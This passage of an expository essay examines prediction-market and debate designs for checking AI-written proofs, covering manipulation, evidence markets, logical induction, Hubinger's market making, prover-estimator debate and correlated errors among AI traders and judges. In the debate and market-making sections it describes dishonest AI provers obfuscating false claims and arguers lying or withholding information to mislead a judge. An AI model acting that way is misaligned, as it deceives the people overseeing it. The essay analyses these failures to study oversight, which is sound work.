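Finally, the model assumes that traders are rational, indifferent to risk, and already have their information, but reading a long proof takes days. Srinivasan and colleagues leave modeling this effort to later work, although it affects how their market deals with collusion. It is also an equilibrium for all traders to repeat the opening forecast of 0.5, but this pays them nothing. They therefore do better by being honest as long as the few dollars they earn are worth the effort. If not, they may all stay at 0.5. A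 lone trader who reads the proof and moves the forecast can't profit if the traders who follow her return to 0.5.

### What the forecast would be about

The formula contains p, s, f and b, but no term for whether the proof is correct. Suppose that readers' impressions depend on how convincing a proof looks, and only indirectly on whether it is correct. This might well be true of proofs by a language model trained to write in the style of good mathematics. Every assumption of the theorem can then hold with "looks convincing" in place of "is correct". The same equilibrium exists, and its price is the probability that the proof looks convincing.

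Readers' impressions can be much better evidence that a manuscript is convincing than that it is correct. Suppose half the manuscripts in a batch are convincing, and 75 per cent of the convincing ones and 25 per cent of the others are correct, so that half the batch is correct, as before. Each reader's impression matches whether the manuscript is convincing 70 per cent of the time, and the impressions are independent given whether it is convincing. After three favourable impressions, the chance that the manuscript is convincing is 0.927, but the chance that it is correct is only 0.71. As favourable impressions accumulate, the chance that it is convincing approaches 1, but the chance that it is correct can't rise above 0.75.

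Traders who understood all this could agree to forecast correctness, and they would have no reason to lie, but they would earn less. The first trader with a favourable impression would move the forecast only from 0.5 to 0.60, for an expected 2.0 dollars, compared with 8.2 dollars for forecasting convincingness. Traders are paid for movement that later traders confirm, and readers can agree more firmly on how a proof looks than on whether it is right. An audit would reverse these incentives. If the auditors' verdict decides her payment, a trader who believes the probability is 0.71 expects to earn less by stating 0.927 than by stating 0.71.

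None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the traders' signals are about the truth of the question. When the question is about the effect of a policy, a sponsor may be content with the best available opinion, and careful traders may have good evidence. But in AI-written proofs, the errors that most need to be caught are those that look fine to competent readers. Those errors mislead traders in the same direction, and more so if the traders are copies of the same language model.

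### Manipulation

In his 2007 book *Predictocracy*, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz had already proposed a market that settles without anyone checking the truth. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, called the proposal "bizarre" in his 2008 review, *Predictocracy (part 2)*. His main complaint was that Abramowicz had failed to deal with manipulation, which he thought was probably a fatal flaw. Someone who wants a high price can buy until the price is high. In an ordinary market, others can profit by selling to the manipulator, because the contracts eventually pay according to the facts. When the contracts pay the closing price instead, those sellers lose money if the manipulator keeps buying.

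McCluskey returned to the subject in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) and judged the newer design an important improvement. A manipulator can't just hold the price up at a known closing time, because the market stops at random and the final forecast determines the payments. If M of the N traders are manipulators, he estimates the chance that one of them makes the final forecast at M/N. An interested party would need many accomplices to be sure of success, and each honest trader the sponsor attracts makes manipulation harder. He still doubted that traders would be honest if they were certain that only the final forecast would ever count, and thought honesty more plausible if the truth might come out.

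The estimate of M/N omits the effect of manipulators who forecast before the last trader. Suppose a proof is wrong and ten honest traders examine it, of whom seven have unfavourable impressions and three favourable ones. Without manipulators, they would lower the forecast from 0.5 to about 0.03. Four manipulators join them, and each raises the forecast by as much as a favourable impression would. The chance that a manipulator comes last is 4/14, or 29 per cent. But even if an honest trader comes last, she will also end at 0.5 if she takes the earlier forecasts at face value, as the theorem requires. Real traders might grow suspicious and discount some of the forecasts, but then they would no longer be behaving as the theorem assumes, and each would have to guess how suspicious the last trader will be.

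The sponsor must also make sure each person reports only once, or a single manipulator could supply all four false forecasts. To do this, the sponsor would need to know who the traders are, which removes the anonymity that Hanson valued in betting markets.

### Experiments

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, are more hopeful about how people would behave. They address the worry that traders would try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, as in the newspaper beauty contest that Keynes compared to the stock market. Building on Abramowicz, they argue that traders who want to coordinate need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can all see, so they will take it at face value and bet on the answer. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also point out that share prices usually respond to company earnings, even though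 no final event reveals what a share was really worth.

They tested this in July 2017 with six people, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds, they randomly split the six into two markets of three. Both markets asked for the probability of drawing a black ball from an urn whose contents only the experimenters knew. Participants learned the colours of five balls drawn at random from the urn, one a minute. One market paid according to the true share of black balls and the other according to its own closing price. Both closed at an unannounced moment, one to two minutes after the last draw.

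The self-resolving markets ended with a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from the ninth round. The urn held 28 per cent black balls, and the self-resolving market closed at 24 per cent while the ordinary market closed at 72. Without that round, the errors are about 0.013 and 0.014. When Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams interviewed the participants two days later, four of the six could explain how the two kinds of market differed. One of the four said it wasn't clear what to do in a self-resolving market except follow the samples and assume that the others were doing the same.

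Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams present their experiment as a case study, too small to show that the two kinds of market generally perform alike. They concede that people may have taken the question at face value because the instructions described the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability. They also didn't test manipulation, and suspect that traders might abandon the convention of betting on the facts at the first sign of it. The task was also easy for a self-resolving market, because random draws from an urn are independent by design and an urn can't be made to look as if it holds more black balls than it does.

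A larger trial by Ahlstrom-Vij in 2020, again with urns, found self-resolving and ordinary markets equally accurate. Lehmann warns that very few of the online participants passed a test on the rules, so many may have traded as if in an ordinary market. *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared three kinds of self-resolving market with an ordinary one, using 78 participants. All three did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. The participants may have known too little about those questions for any payment rule to help.

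Karger and colleagues ran a much larger test of a related idea in 2021, with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. They paid one group a fixed amount, scored a second against real outcomes, and scored a third against the predictions of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first. It was about as accurate as the second, spent as much time, and consulted as many sources. But according to Lehmann, the experimenters also scored the superforecasters against real outcomes. The third group was therefore predicting people who had good reason to seek the truth, whereas the last trader in a self-resolving market receives a flat fee whatever she says.

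Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* examines whether such payments can persuade people to do any work. Traders buy or sell one unit of an asset whose value is the share of people who answer "yes" to a question, and they can first learn something relevant at a cost. In an experiment on a simple prediction task, the market led people to seek out costly information and reveal it. Lehmann describes a closely related trial by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that compared this with other ways of paying. Participants had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and could draw marbles from the chosen box if they first did some unpaid work. People who bet on the true answer did the most work, those who bet on each other's answers did less, and those on fixed pay did the least.

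## Markets settled by evidence or by challenges

In the evidence markets that Hossain and colleagues propose, a trader who finds a fatal gap in a proof can submit it as evidence for other traders to read, which she can't do in a self-resolving market. The sponsor pays her for the evidence even if she places no bet. If no outside check is available, the submitted evidence also settles the market.

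Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*, an informal account from the company where two of the designers work, describes a choice between two language models for reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts. A lawyer who has never placed a bet submits a clause that one model misreads and the other reads correctly. Other people add more clauses, and traders bet on which model will do better. The clauses form a test of the two models, so collecting them produces an answer that no outside event would ever provide.

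### How an evidence market pays and settles

The payment formula is Hanson's logarithmic rule with one change. The liquidity parameter b no longer stays fixed but falls as the evidence improves. If a trader's evidence lowers b from b₁ to b₂ and she moves the price from p to r, she receives:

- b₂ ln(r) − b₁ ln(p) if the answer is yes
- b₂ ln(1 − r) − b₁ ln(1 − p) if the answer is no

A trader who submits no evidence leaves b unchanged and faces the ordinary rule. At a price of 0.6, a trader whose evidence lowers b from 100 to 90 dollars without changing the price gains 5.1 dollars if the answer is yes and 9.2 dollars if it is no. If the price is the right probability, her expected gain is 6.7 dollars. It would be 6.9 dollars at a price of 0.5 but only 56 cents at 0.99, because the expected gain shrinks as traders become more certain. If b starts at 100 dollars, the sponsor can still lose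 at most 69.3 dollars.

When an outside event such as an audit settles the market, Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader does best by submitting all her evidence and stating her true belief. Without an outside event, settlement works as follows:

1. The sponsor chooses a number of items, K, and a temperature, τ.
2. Each item that the market admits counts for or against each possible answer.
3. Once K items are in, the market calculates the share of them that supports each answer.
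4. It draws the winning answer at random, giving each answer a chance proportional to exp(share/τ). This formula is called a softmax.

The draw nearly always picks the answer with more support when the temperature is low, but it gets close to a coin toss as the temperature rises.

The randomness limits what traders can gain by hiding evidence. Someone who owns contracts that pay if a proof is correct might otherwise keep quiet about an error. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding evidence shifts a trader's probabilities for the possible answers by at most n/(τK) in total, where n is the number of items she holds. With K at 100 and τ at 0.1, a trader with one item can change the chance of "correct" by at most 5 percentage points, and a trader with ten items by at most 50. A higher temperature lowers these limits. The sponsor can make the maximum gain from withholding as small as she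 likes, so full and honest reporting is approximately the best strategy.

This protection can make settlement almost arbitrary. If b starts at 100 dollars, K is 100 and τ is 0.1, the formula in their proof caps the gain from withholding a single item at about 341 dollars. The actual gain would be much smaller, but the cap gives no useful protection because it is far more than the sponsor could lose. To lower it to 1 dollar, she would have to raise τ to about 4.7. Even if all the evidence supported one answer, the market would then settle on that answer only 55 per cent of the time. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a high temperature makes settlement less sharp. Gensyn replies that the draw only determines who gets paid, and that people who want the answer should look at the evidence.

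The result also assumes that traders already have their evidence and can withhold it but not fabricate it. Hossain and colleagues leave the case where finding evidence takes effort or money to later work.

### One fatal gap among a hundred items

Suppose an AI system writes a proof with 100 steps. Readers submit 99 items, each confirming that a different step is valid. Another reader shows that step 57 doesn't follow from the earlier steps and can't be repaired, so the proof is wrong. But 99 per cent of the items support "correct" and 1 per cent support "incorrect". With τ at 0.1, the odds that the market settles on "correct" are exp((0.99 − 0.01)/0.1), or about 18,000 to 1.

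All 99 confirmations are true and the traders have hidden nothing. The mistake is to count each item of evidence as a vote. A proof with one invalid step doesn't establish its conclusion, however many other steps are sound. Counting does make sense for comparing language models, since a model that misreads one clause in a hundred may still be the better choice.

The reader who found the gap can't profit from betting on it either. Suppose the price is 0.90 and b is still close to 100 dollars. If she lowers the price to 0.02, she will almost certainly lose about 381 dollars when the market settles on "correct". Pushing the price towards 1 would instead gain her about 10 dollars. With an audit, lowering the price to 0.02 would earn her 228 dollars.

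She would also be paid little for the evidence itself. If the gap lowers b by 1 dollar and the price stays at 0.99, the payment averages less than 6 cents. The payment depends on how uncertain the traders are, so it is small when they are confident in a wrong proof, which is when a sponsor most needs a correction. Gensyn presents this dependence as an advantage because the market pays most for evidence when it "knows the least".

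The evidence remains public, however, and anyone who reads it can check step 57. Hossain and colleagues point out that a sponsor can apply any rule she likes to the evidence, whichever answer the draw picks. She could reject the proof over one confirmed gap. The evidence would then have shown the proof to be wrong while the market price was still close to 1.

### Filtering and weighting the evidence

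Screening submissions with a language model, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, would not solve this problem. The model would reject any submission that is irrelevant, false or repetitive, but it would have no grounds for rejecting the 99 confirmations, which are all relevant and true and concern different steps. Hossain and colleagues decided against asking traders to vet each other's evidence, because a trader who has already bet has a reason to approve only what helps her.

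The model can also make mistakes, so traders may challenge its decisions. They bid for the right by offering a stake, and the highest bidder submits a written argument. The model then reconsiders its decision using the full history. If it changes the decision, the challenger gets her stake back plus a small reward. Otherwise, she loses the stake. With a stake of 100 dollars and a reward of 10, a challenger with no other bets needs to be at least 91 per cent sure that the model will change its decision. If she has found a kind of error that the model can't detect, she should expect to lose. Hossain and colleagues concede that the model is a central point of failure, though they expect such errors to become rarer as models improve.

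A market could also give important evidence more weight. In their main example, Hossain and colleagues score an item by dividing the number of answers it counts against by the number it supports. This gives a high score to a question that only one of several language models gets right. But when the only answers are "correct" and "incorrect", every item that supports just one of them scores 1, so the fatal gap scores the same as a routine check.

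For markets that settle on an outside event, they suggest instead scoring each item by how much it changes the judge model's own forecast. This score does distinguish the two kinds of item. A gap that lowers the forecast from 0.90 to 0.02 would score about 2.16, while a routine check that raises it from 0.90 to 0.91 would score about 0.0006. A sponsor could use this score to set payments for evidence, but the settlement rule would still count the two items equally.

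She could also change that rule. The gap would need to weigh as much as 99 ordinary items to make the odds even, and as much as about 9,800 to favor "incorrect" by 18,000 to 1. Someone would then have to decide which gaps deserve so much weight, and a judge who mistakes a harmless omission in an informal proof for a fatal gap would rule a correct proof incorrect.

Large weights would also encourage traders to hide evidence. Suppose the price is 0.10 and one trader knows of a fatal gap in the proof that nobody else has found. If she reveals it and bets against the proof, she gains about 10 dollars. If she hides it and bets on the proof, she could make up to 230 dollars, as long as nobody else finds the gap and the remaining evidence favours the proof. The theorem protects less against withholding when one trader holds a large share of the evidence, and here a single item may outweigh all the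 others.

The simplest repair is a veto, so that one fatal gap accepted by the judge settles the market on "incorrect". This suits proofs, which a single fatal gap invalidates, but it makes the result depend entirely on the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts one fabricated gap in a hundred, and its errors are independent, someone who submits a hundred fabrications has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Challenges would catch some fabrications, and Hossain and colleagues mention that a sponsor could require a stake with each submission. Gensyn accepts that evidence markets are unsuitable where no judge can affordably distinguish real evidence from fabricated evidence. Difficult proofs may be such a case, because reliably telling a fatal gap from a harmless omission is much of the work of checking them.

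### Settling bets by answering challenges

A proof is correct if every step has a justification, so one challenge that nobody can answer outweighs any number that are answered successfully. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) design a market for claims with this kind of structure in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*.

Simpler claims need only small changes to an ordinary contract. If the claim is that something exists, the contract can pay when someone finds an example. If the claim is that something never happens, the contract can pay immediately and require the holder to return the money if it does happen. Neither method works for a claim of the form "for every x there is a y". Finding a y for one x doesn't prove the claim, and failing to find a y for some x doesn't disprove it, since the search may not have gone far enough.

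Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn such a claim into a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapting an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The Falsifier chooses whenever the claim contains "for every", and the Verifier whenever it contains "there is". Once all the choices are made, the remaining statement can be checked directly. If it is true, the Verifier wins a dollar; otherwise the Falsifier does. Traders buy and sell the right to play as the Verifier, and the price of that right replaces the usual contract price.

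The Jacobian conjecture has this form: for every polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant, there is a polynomial map that reverses it. Suppose the Falsifier names the map (x + y², y, z), whose determinant is 1. The Verifier answers with (x − y², y, z). Applying the second map to the result of the first gives (x + y² − y², y, z), which is (x, y, z), so the Verifier wins.

The Verifier could win any number of rounds like this even though the conjecture is false. But if the Falsifier names Alpöge's map, none of her answers will work, because that map sends three points to the same point. In this version of the game, players may also name several objects at once. For example, the Falsifier can demand inverses for ten maps, and the Verifier can offer ten candidates for an inverse and win if one of them works.

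A trader who discovered Alpöge's map while the Verifier's side was selling for 90 cents could therefore have taken the other side for 10 cents. However, the theoretical game has no deadline, so a Verifier without an answer can keep searching forever and never concede, even though her contract loses its value. A practical market would need a time limit, and the Verifier would sometimes lose on true claims because she couldn't find an answer in time.

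A market might instead pay according to whether a claim holds among the first t numbers, with t increasing every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the claim that some number x is at least as large as every number y to show why this fails. The claim is false because there is no largest number. But among numbers up to t, x = t satisfies it, however large t becomes. In the game, the Verifier has to name x first, and the Falsifier wins by answering with x + 1.

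They prove that in an idealised market whose traders are computer programs, a claim's price approaches 1 if some program can win as the Verifier against every opposing program. They call such claims constructively true. Some true claims are not constructively true. One example is the claim that for every computer program there is a number of steps by which it will have stopped, if it ever stops. This is true because any program that stops does so after some number of steps. But a Verifier that could always name a large enough number could tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the price of this claim will approach 1.

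One side may also have to do much more work than the other. The Falsifier can write down a complicated map in seconds, while the Verifier may need weeks of computing to find its inverse. If answering costs 20 cents per contract, a trader who is certain that the claim is true will pay no more than 80 cents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest selling the playing strategies separately, so that their cost can be added back to the price. They think this might also make an automatic market maker feasible. In their basic design, it isn't obvious how a market maker would play the game, and without one, a lone expert again has to find someone willing to bet against her.

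### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that covers every sentence in a formal mathematical language. A program works through all possible proofs and produces a growing list of theorems. A share in a sentence is worth $1 once the sentence appears on the list. The traders are also programs, and the time they take to choose their trades can grow only moderately from one day to the next. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They call a market with this property a logical inductor.

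The algorithm adds trading programs to a group each day and gives each program a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the whole group can gain at most a tiny amount. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the group could too, so keeping the group's profits small prevents any trader from doing so.

This means that every price must eventually settle. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices must also become consistent with each other. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, and the program then proves that at least one of the two is true. Her shares cost 5 dollars and are now worth at least 10, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true. If she kept finding such bargains, she could make unlimited profits.

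The result closest to checking AI-written mathematics concerns theorems that are easy to state but slow to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program that states a new theorem each day, with proofs that take longer and longer to find. They show that the market price of each new theorem is eventually close to 1 on the day it appears, perhaps years before the proof. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in new theorems at low prices and collecting when the proofs arrived. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

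An AI system whose claims always turned out to be theorems could earn the same trust. Real systems also make false claims, so the best available price may be only an average success rate. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of distant digits of π. If traders have no quick way to predict them, the market ends up giving each digit about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, which is a sensible estimate but doesn't identify which digits are 7s.

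The market also depends on proofs eventually arriving. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that it relies on a fixed set of axioms and can't explain why anyone should trust those axioms. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run.

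These guarantees can't certify a particular proof today, because they allow any finite number of mistakes. If a false sentence is priced at 0.99, a trader who sells one share gains only 99 cents, not an unlimited profit. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because no one can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave, for each sentence and each level of confidence, the date after which the price must exceed that level if the sentence is a theorem. A computer could then search for a proof of the sentence while also searching for a level that the price failed to exceed on some day after the date for that level. The first search would succeed if the sentence is a theorem, and the second would succeed if it isn't, because the price of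 a sentence that can't be proved settles somewhere below 1. Together the searches would decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which logicians have shown to be impossible for theories strong enough to describe computer programs.

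## Markets whose traders are AI systems

The traders in a logical inductor exist only in a mathematical proof, but real AI systems can trade too. They appeal mainly because they can read everything. A sponsor with 200 AI-written manuscripts would struggle to find enough qualified readers, but she can run as many copies of a language model as she can pay for. Sarah Rajtmajer, who builds such markets, explains in Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns* that researchers are good at betting on replications, but markets of people are expensive and slow. A sponsor can also train an AI trader by using the payment from a proper scoring rule as its reward, which reinforces whatever led to accurate forecasts.

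Traders in a market also have to learn from each other's trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 1,772 small markets that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Three AI traders each received part of the information about a yes-or-no question, and the parts together always determined the answer. The median price of the right answer was almost 1 in the two easiest kinds of puzzle, 0.73 in a harder kind, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. When Galanis ran more markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these models did better on the three easier kinds but not on the hardest, where they made fewer confident mistakes and left more prices near 0.5. People reach a similar limit in comparable experiments.

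### One model predicts and another argues

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a training method for two models and a human judge in *AI safety via market making*. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. One model, the predictor, states the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end of the process.
2. A second model, the arguer, sees this prediction and writes an argument meant to lead the judge to a very different answer.
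3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its prediction.
4. The two models take turns until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives her own probability.
6. Training rewards the predictor for how close each prediction came to the judge's answer, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the next prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a proof is correct, and the predictor starts at 0.90. The arguer shows that step 57 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and earns 0.80 when the prediction drops to 0.10. It then claims that a well-known lemma fills the gap, and earns another 0.50 when the prediction rises to 0.60. Finally, it points out that the lemma needs a condition the proof doesn't meet. The prediction falls to 0.03, no further argument changes it, and the judge gives a probability of 0.02. The predictor would have scored better by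 starting near 0.02, and training pushes it towards doing so on similar proofs. After training, the sponsor discards the arguer and keeps the predictor. Without hearing any arguments, the predictor should then give the answer the judge would eventually reach.

Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker and the arguer to a trader who can influence the event she bets on. If a "yes" contract costs 90 cents and she has an argument that will lower the judge's probability of "yes" to 0.10, she can buy "no" contracts at 10 cents each, which will soon be worth 90 cents. When no such profitable trade remains, the price reflects every argument she could make, including those she hasn't presented.

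Hubinger wants both models to be myopic, meaning that each considers only its reward for the current step. Otherwise the arguer could earn more in total by releasing its information in small pieces. He expects that detecting whether a model plans over several steps at all will be easier than working out how far ahead it plans.

The process settles at a probability that no argument from the arguer can shift. If the predictor is accurate, this probability is the judge's settled belief. It matches the truth if the arguer can find a decisive argument, the judge can check it, and no misleading argument convinces her more. An argument that points out a fatal gap in a proof can meet these conditions, since a competent judge can often check a single step. But a final probability near 1 shows only that the arguer found no gap that the judge would accept.

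Hubinger admits that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. To discourage lies, he would let the arguer question the earlier version of itself that wrote an argument and inspect its internal workings. If the arguer can always expose a lie later, the predictor will learn that lies don't affect the final answer, and the arguer will earn nothing by telling them. This does not help with lies that the arguer can't expose, or with honest mistakes that the judge shares.

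Commenters on the post raised further problems. There may be no resting point if, for every answer, the arguer can say something that moves the judge away from it. Some questions also take too long to settle. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question still unsettled after centuries of argument. Hubinger replied that he couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

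Long solutions cause a related difficulty. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a thousand. In a debate, two models can find a disputed addition in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so she would have to see all 999 additions. Hubinger proposed letting arguments cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions, so that the judge would only have to check that the sums of the two halves add up to the total. The reader who had raised the problem objected that such citations can be circular. A predictor that wrongly answers 2 to "What is 8 − 5?" can cite that answer to support its wrong answer of 8 to "What is 2 + 5?", and can cite the second answer to support the first.

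### A trial of market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 language models from three families. The same model played both roles. It judged a claim and gave a probability, wrote an argument to shift that probability, and judged the claim again. The process stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. No human judge took part, so the process settled on the model's own belief.

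Gho and colleagues could score the answers to the five sets of questions. They compared the accuracy of each model's final judgement with that of its first. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Subject of the questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
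| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of two openly released GPT models, became less accurate on four of the five sets. A mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they reason well enough to use the arguments but have room to improve.

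A model's first answer is also a weak baseline, because the model might improve simply by thinking again. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence against this explanation, reporting that three rounds of self-revision lowered a model's accuracy on the questions about misconceptions from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent. The 2025 trial did not test the hardest part of Hubinger's proposal, because it used neither human judges nor arguers that were trying to deceive.

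### Betting on the parts of an argument

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has two AI systems argue over an answer by breaking it into smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. A dishonest system can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent can only challenge a range at random. After three rounds of this, the chance that the opponent has picked the range containing a factor every time is one in a thousand.

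Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent state probabilities instead:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true and how these probabilities depend on each other.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
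4. The prover breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. If they imply a different probability for the subclaim, the prover gains or loses the difference, depending on whether it named the right direction.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, which settles the last bet.

The estimator quotes prices like a market maker, and the prover makes money on average only if it can identify which price is wrong. For the false claim about the prime, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor and specify that exactly one range contains one. The prover can't locate the factor either. If it picks a range at random and bets that 0.90 is too low, it gains 0.10 nine times in ten and loses 0.90 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

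Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't profitably bet against on average, using not much more computation than the prover. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to break claims into only a few subclaims at a time.

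An estimator can also use this strategy against a true claim. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps. The estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being valid but treats it as certain that exactly one is wrong. It then rejects the conclusion, although its estimate for each step is off by only 0.01.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are arranged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If a randomly chosen quarter is always flawed, each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so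 ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

For the proof, a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 100. Breaking the proof down gradually doesn't avoid this problem. If a prover halves a 128-step proof seven times, ρ is 2 at each halving, and training needs about 2^7, or 128, debates to get a useful signal. An opponent who chose which half to challenge at random would also find a single wrong step about once in 128 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical subclaims might instead need machine-checked proofs in Lean, with their protocol reserved for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

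The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that could come up. If either assumption fails, the protocol rejects the prover's argument, so a sponsor would lose some correct solutions, but the prover still couldn't expect to profit from false ones. The guarantee applies to average payoffs over many questions, not to the verdict on any one of them. An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the resulting error in the main theorem. The result remains theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

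### Bots that price published papers

*A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer et al., 2021) describes a market in which only simple programs trade. The programs bet on whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. According to Penn State, they learn from features of each paper, such as its authors and institutions, statistics, wording and later mentions. They don't follow the paper's argument as an expert reader would.

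The researchers tested the market on 192 papers whose findings other scientists had tried to replicate. The bots scored only 68 of them, about 35 per cent, and got roughly 90 per cent of those right. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports that markets of human researchers correctly predicted 73 per cent of 104 replications. The bots may have done better only because they traded on the easier papers. A sponsor who used the bots' scores and tossed a coin for each of the other 124 papers would have been right on about 64 per cent of all 192.

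A bot's refusal to trade on a paper is useful if it shows a sponsor that the paper needs a human reader, but she would still have to find readers for nearly two-thirds of the papers. Manuscripts by AI systems would probably be harder for such bots, since no later work mentions a new manuscript and its author may have no track record. Its wording is also a poor guide to its quality when a language model can imitate the style of a sound paper. Rajtmajer and her colleague C. Lee Giles propose combining bots with human traders, and *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) develops the idea.

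### Traders that make the same mistakes

The main objection to AI traders is that they tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose five traders are each right about a proof 80 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five AI traders each judge proofs correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and four of the five add nothing. Unanimous agreement is even more misleading. When half the proofs are correct and all five traders judge one favourably, the right price is 0.999 if their errors are independent, but only 0.80 if they share all their errors.

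Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. An AI auditor could confirm AI traders' errors in the same way.

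Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

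n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, not the stability of an argument. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller open models in two ways, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

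If the five traders in the example all shared one judgement on 56 per cent of proofs and judged the rest independently, their correlation would be 0.56. Their majority would be right 86 per cent of the time, and when all five agreed, they would be right 84 per cent of the time. A sponsor who treated their agreement as near-certainty would accept a wrong answer in about one in six of those cases.

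A majority vote can be less accurate than the best individual model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote provides no way to tell which one.

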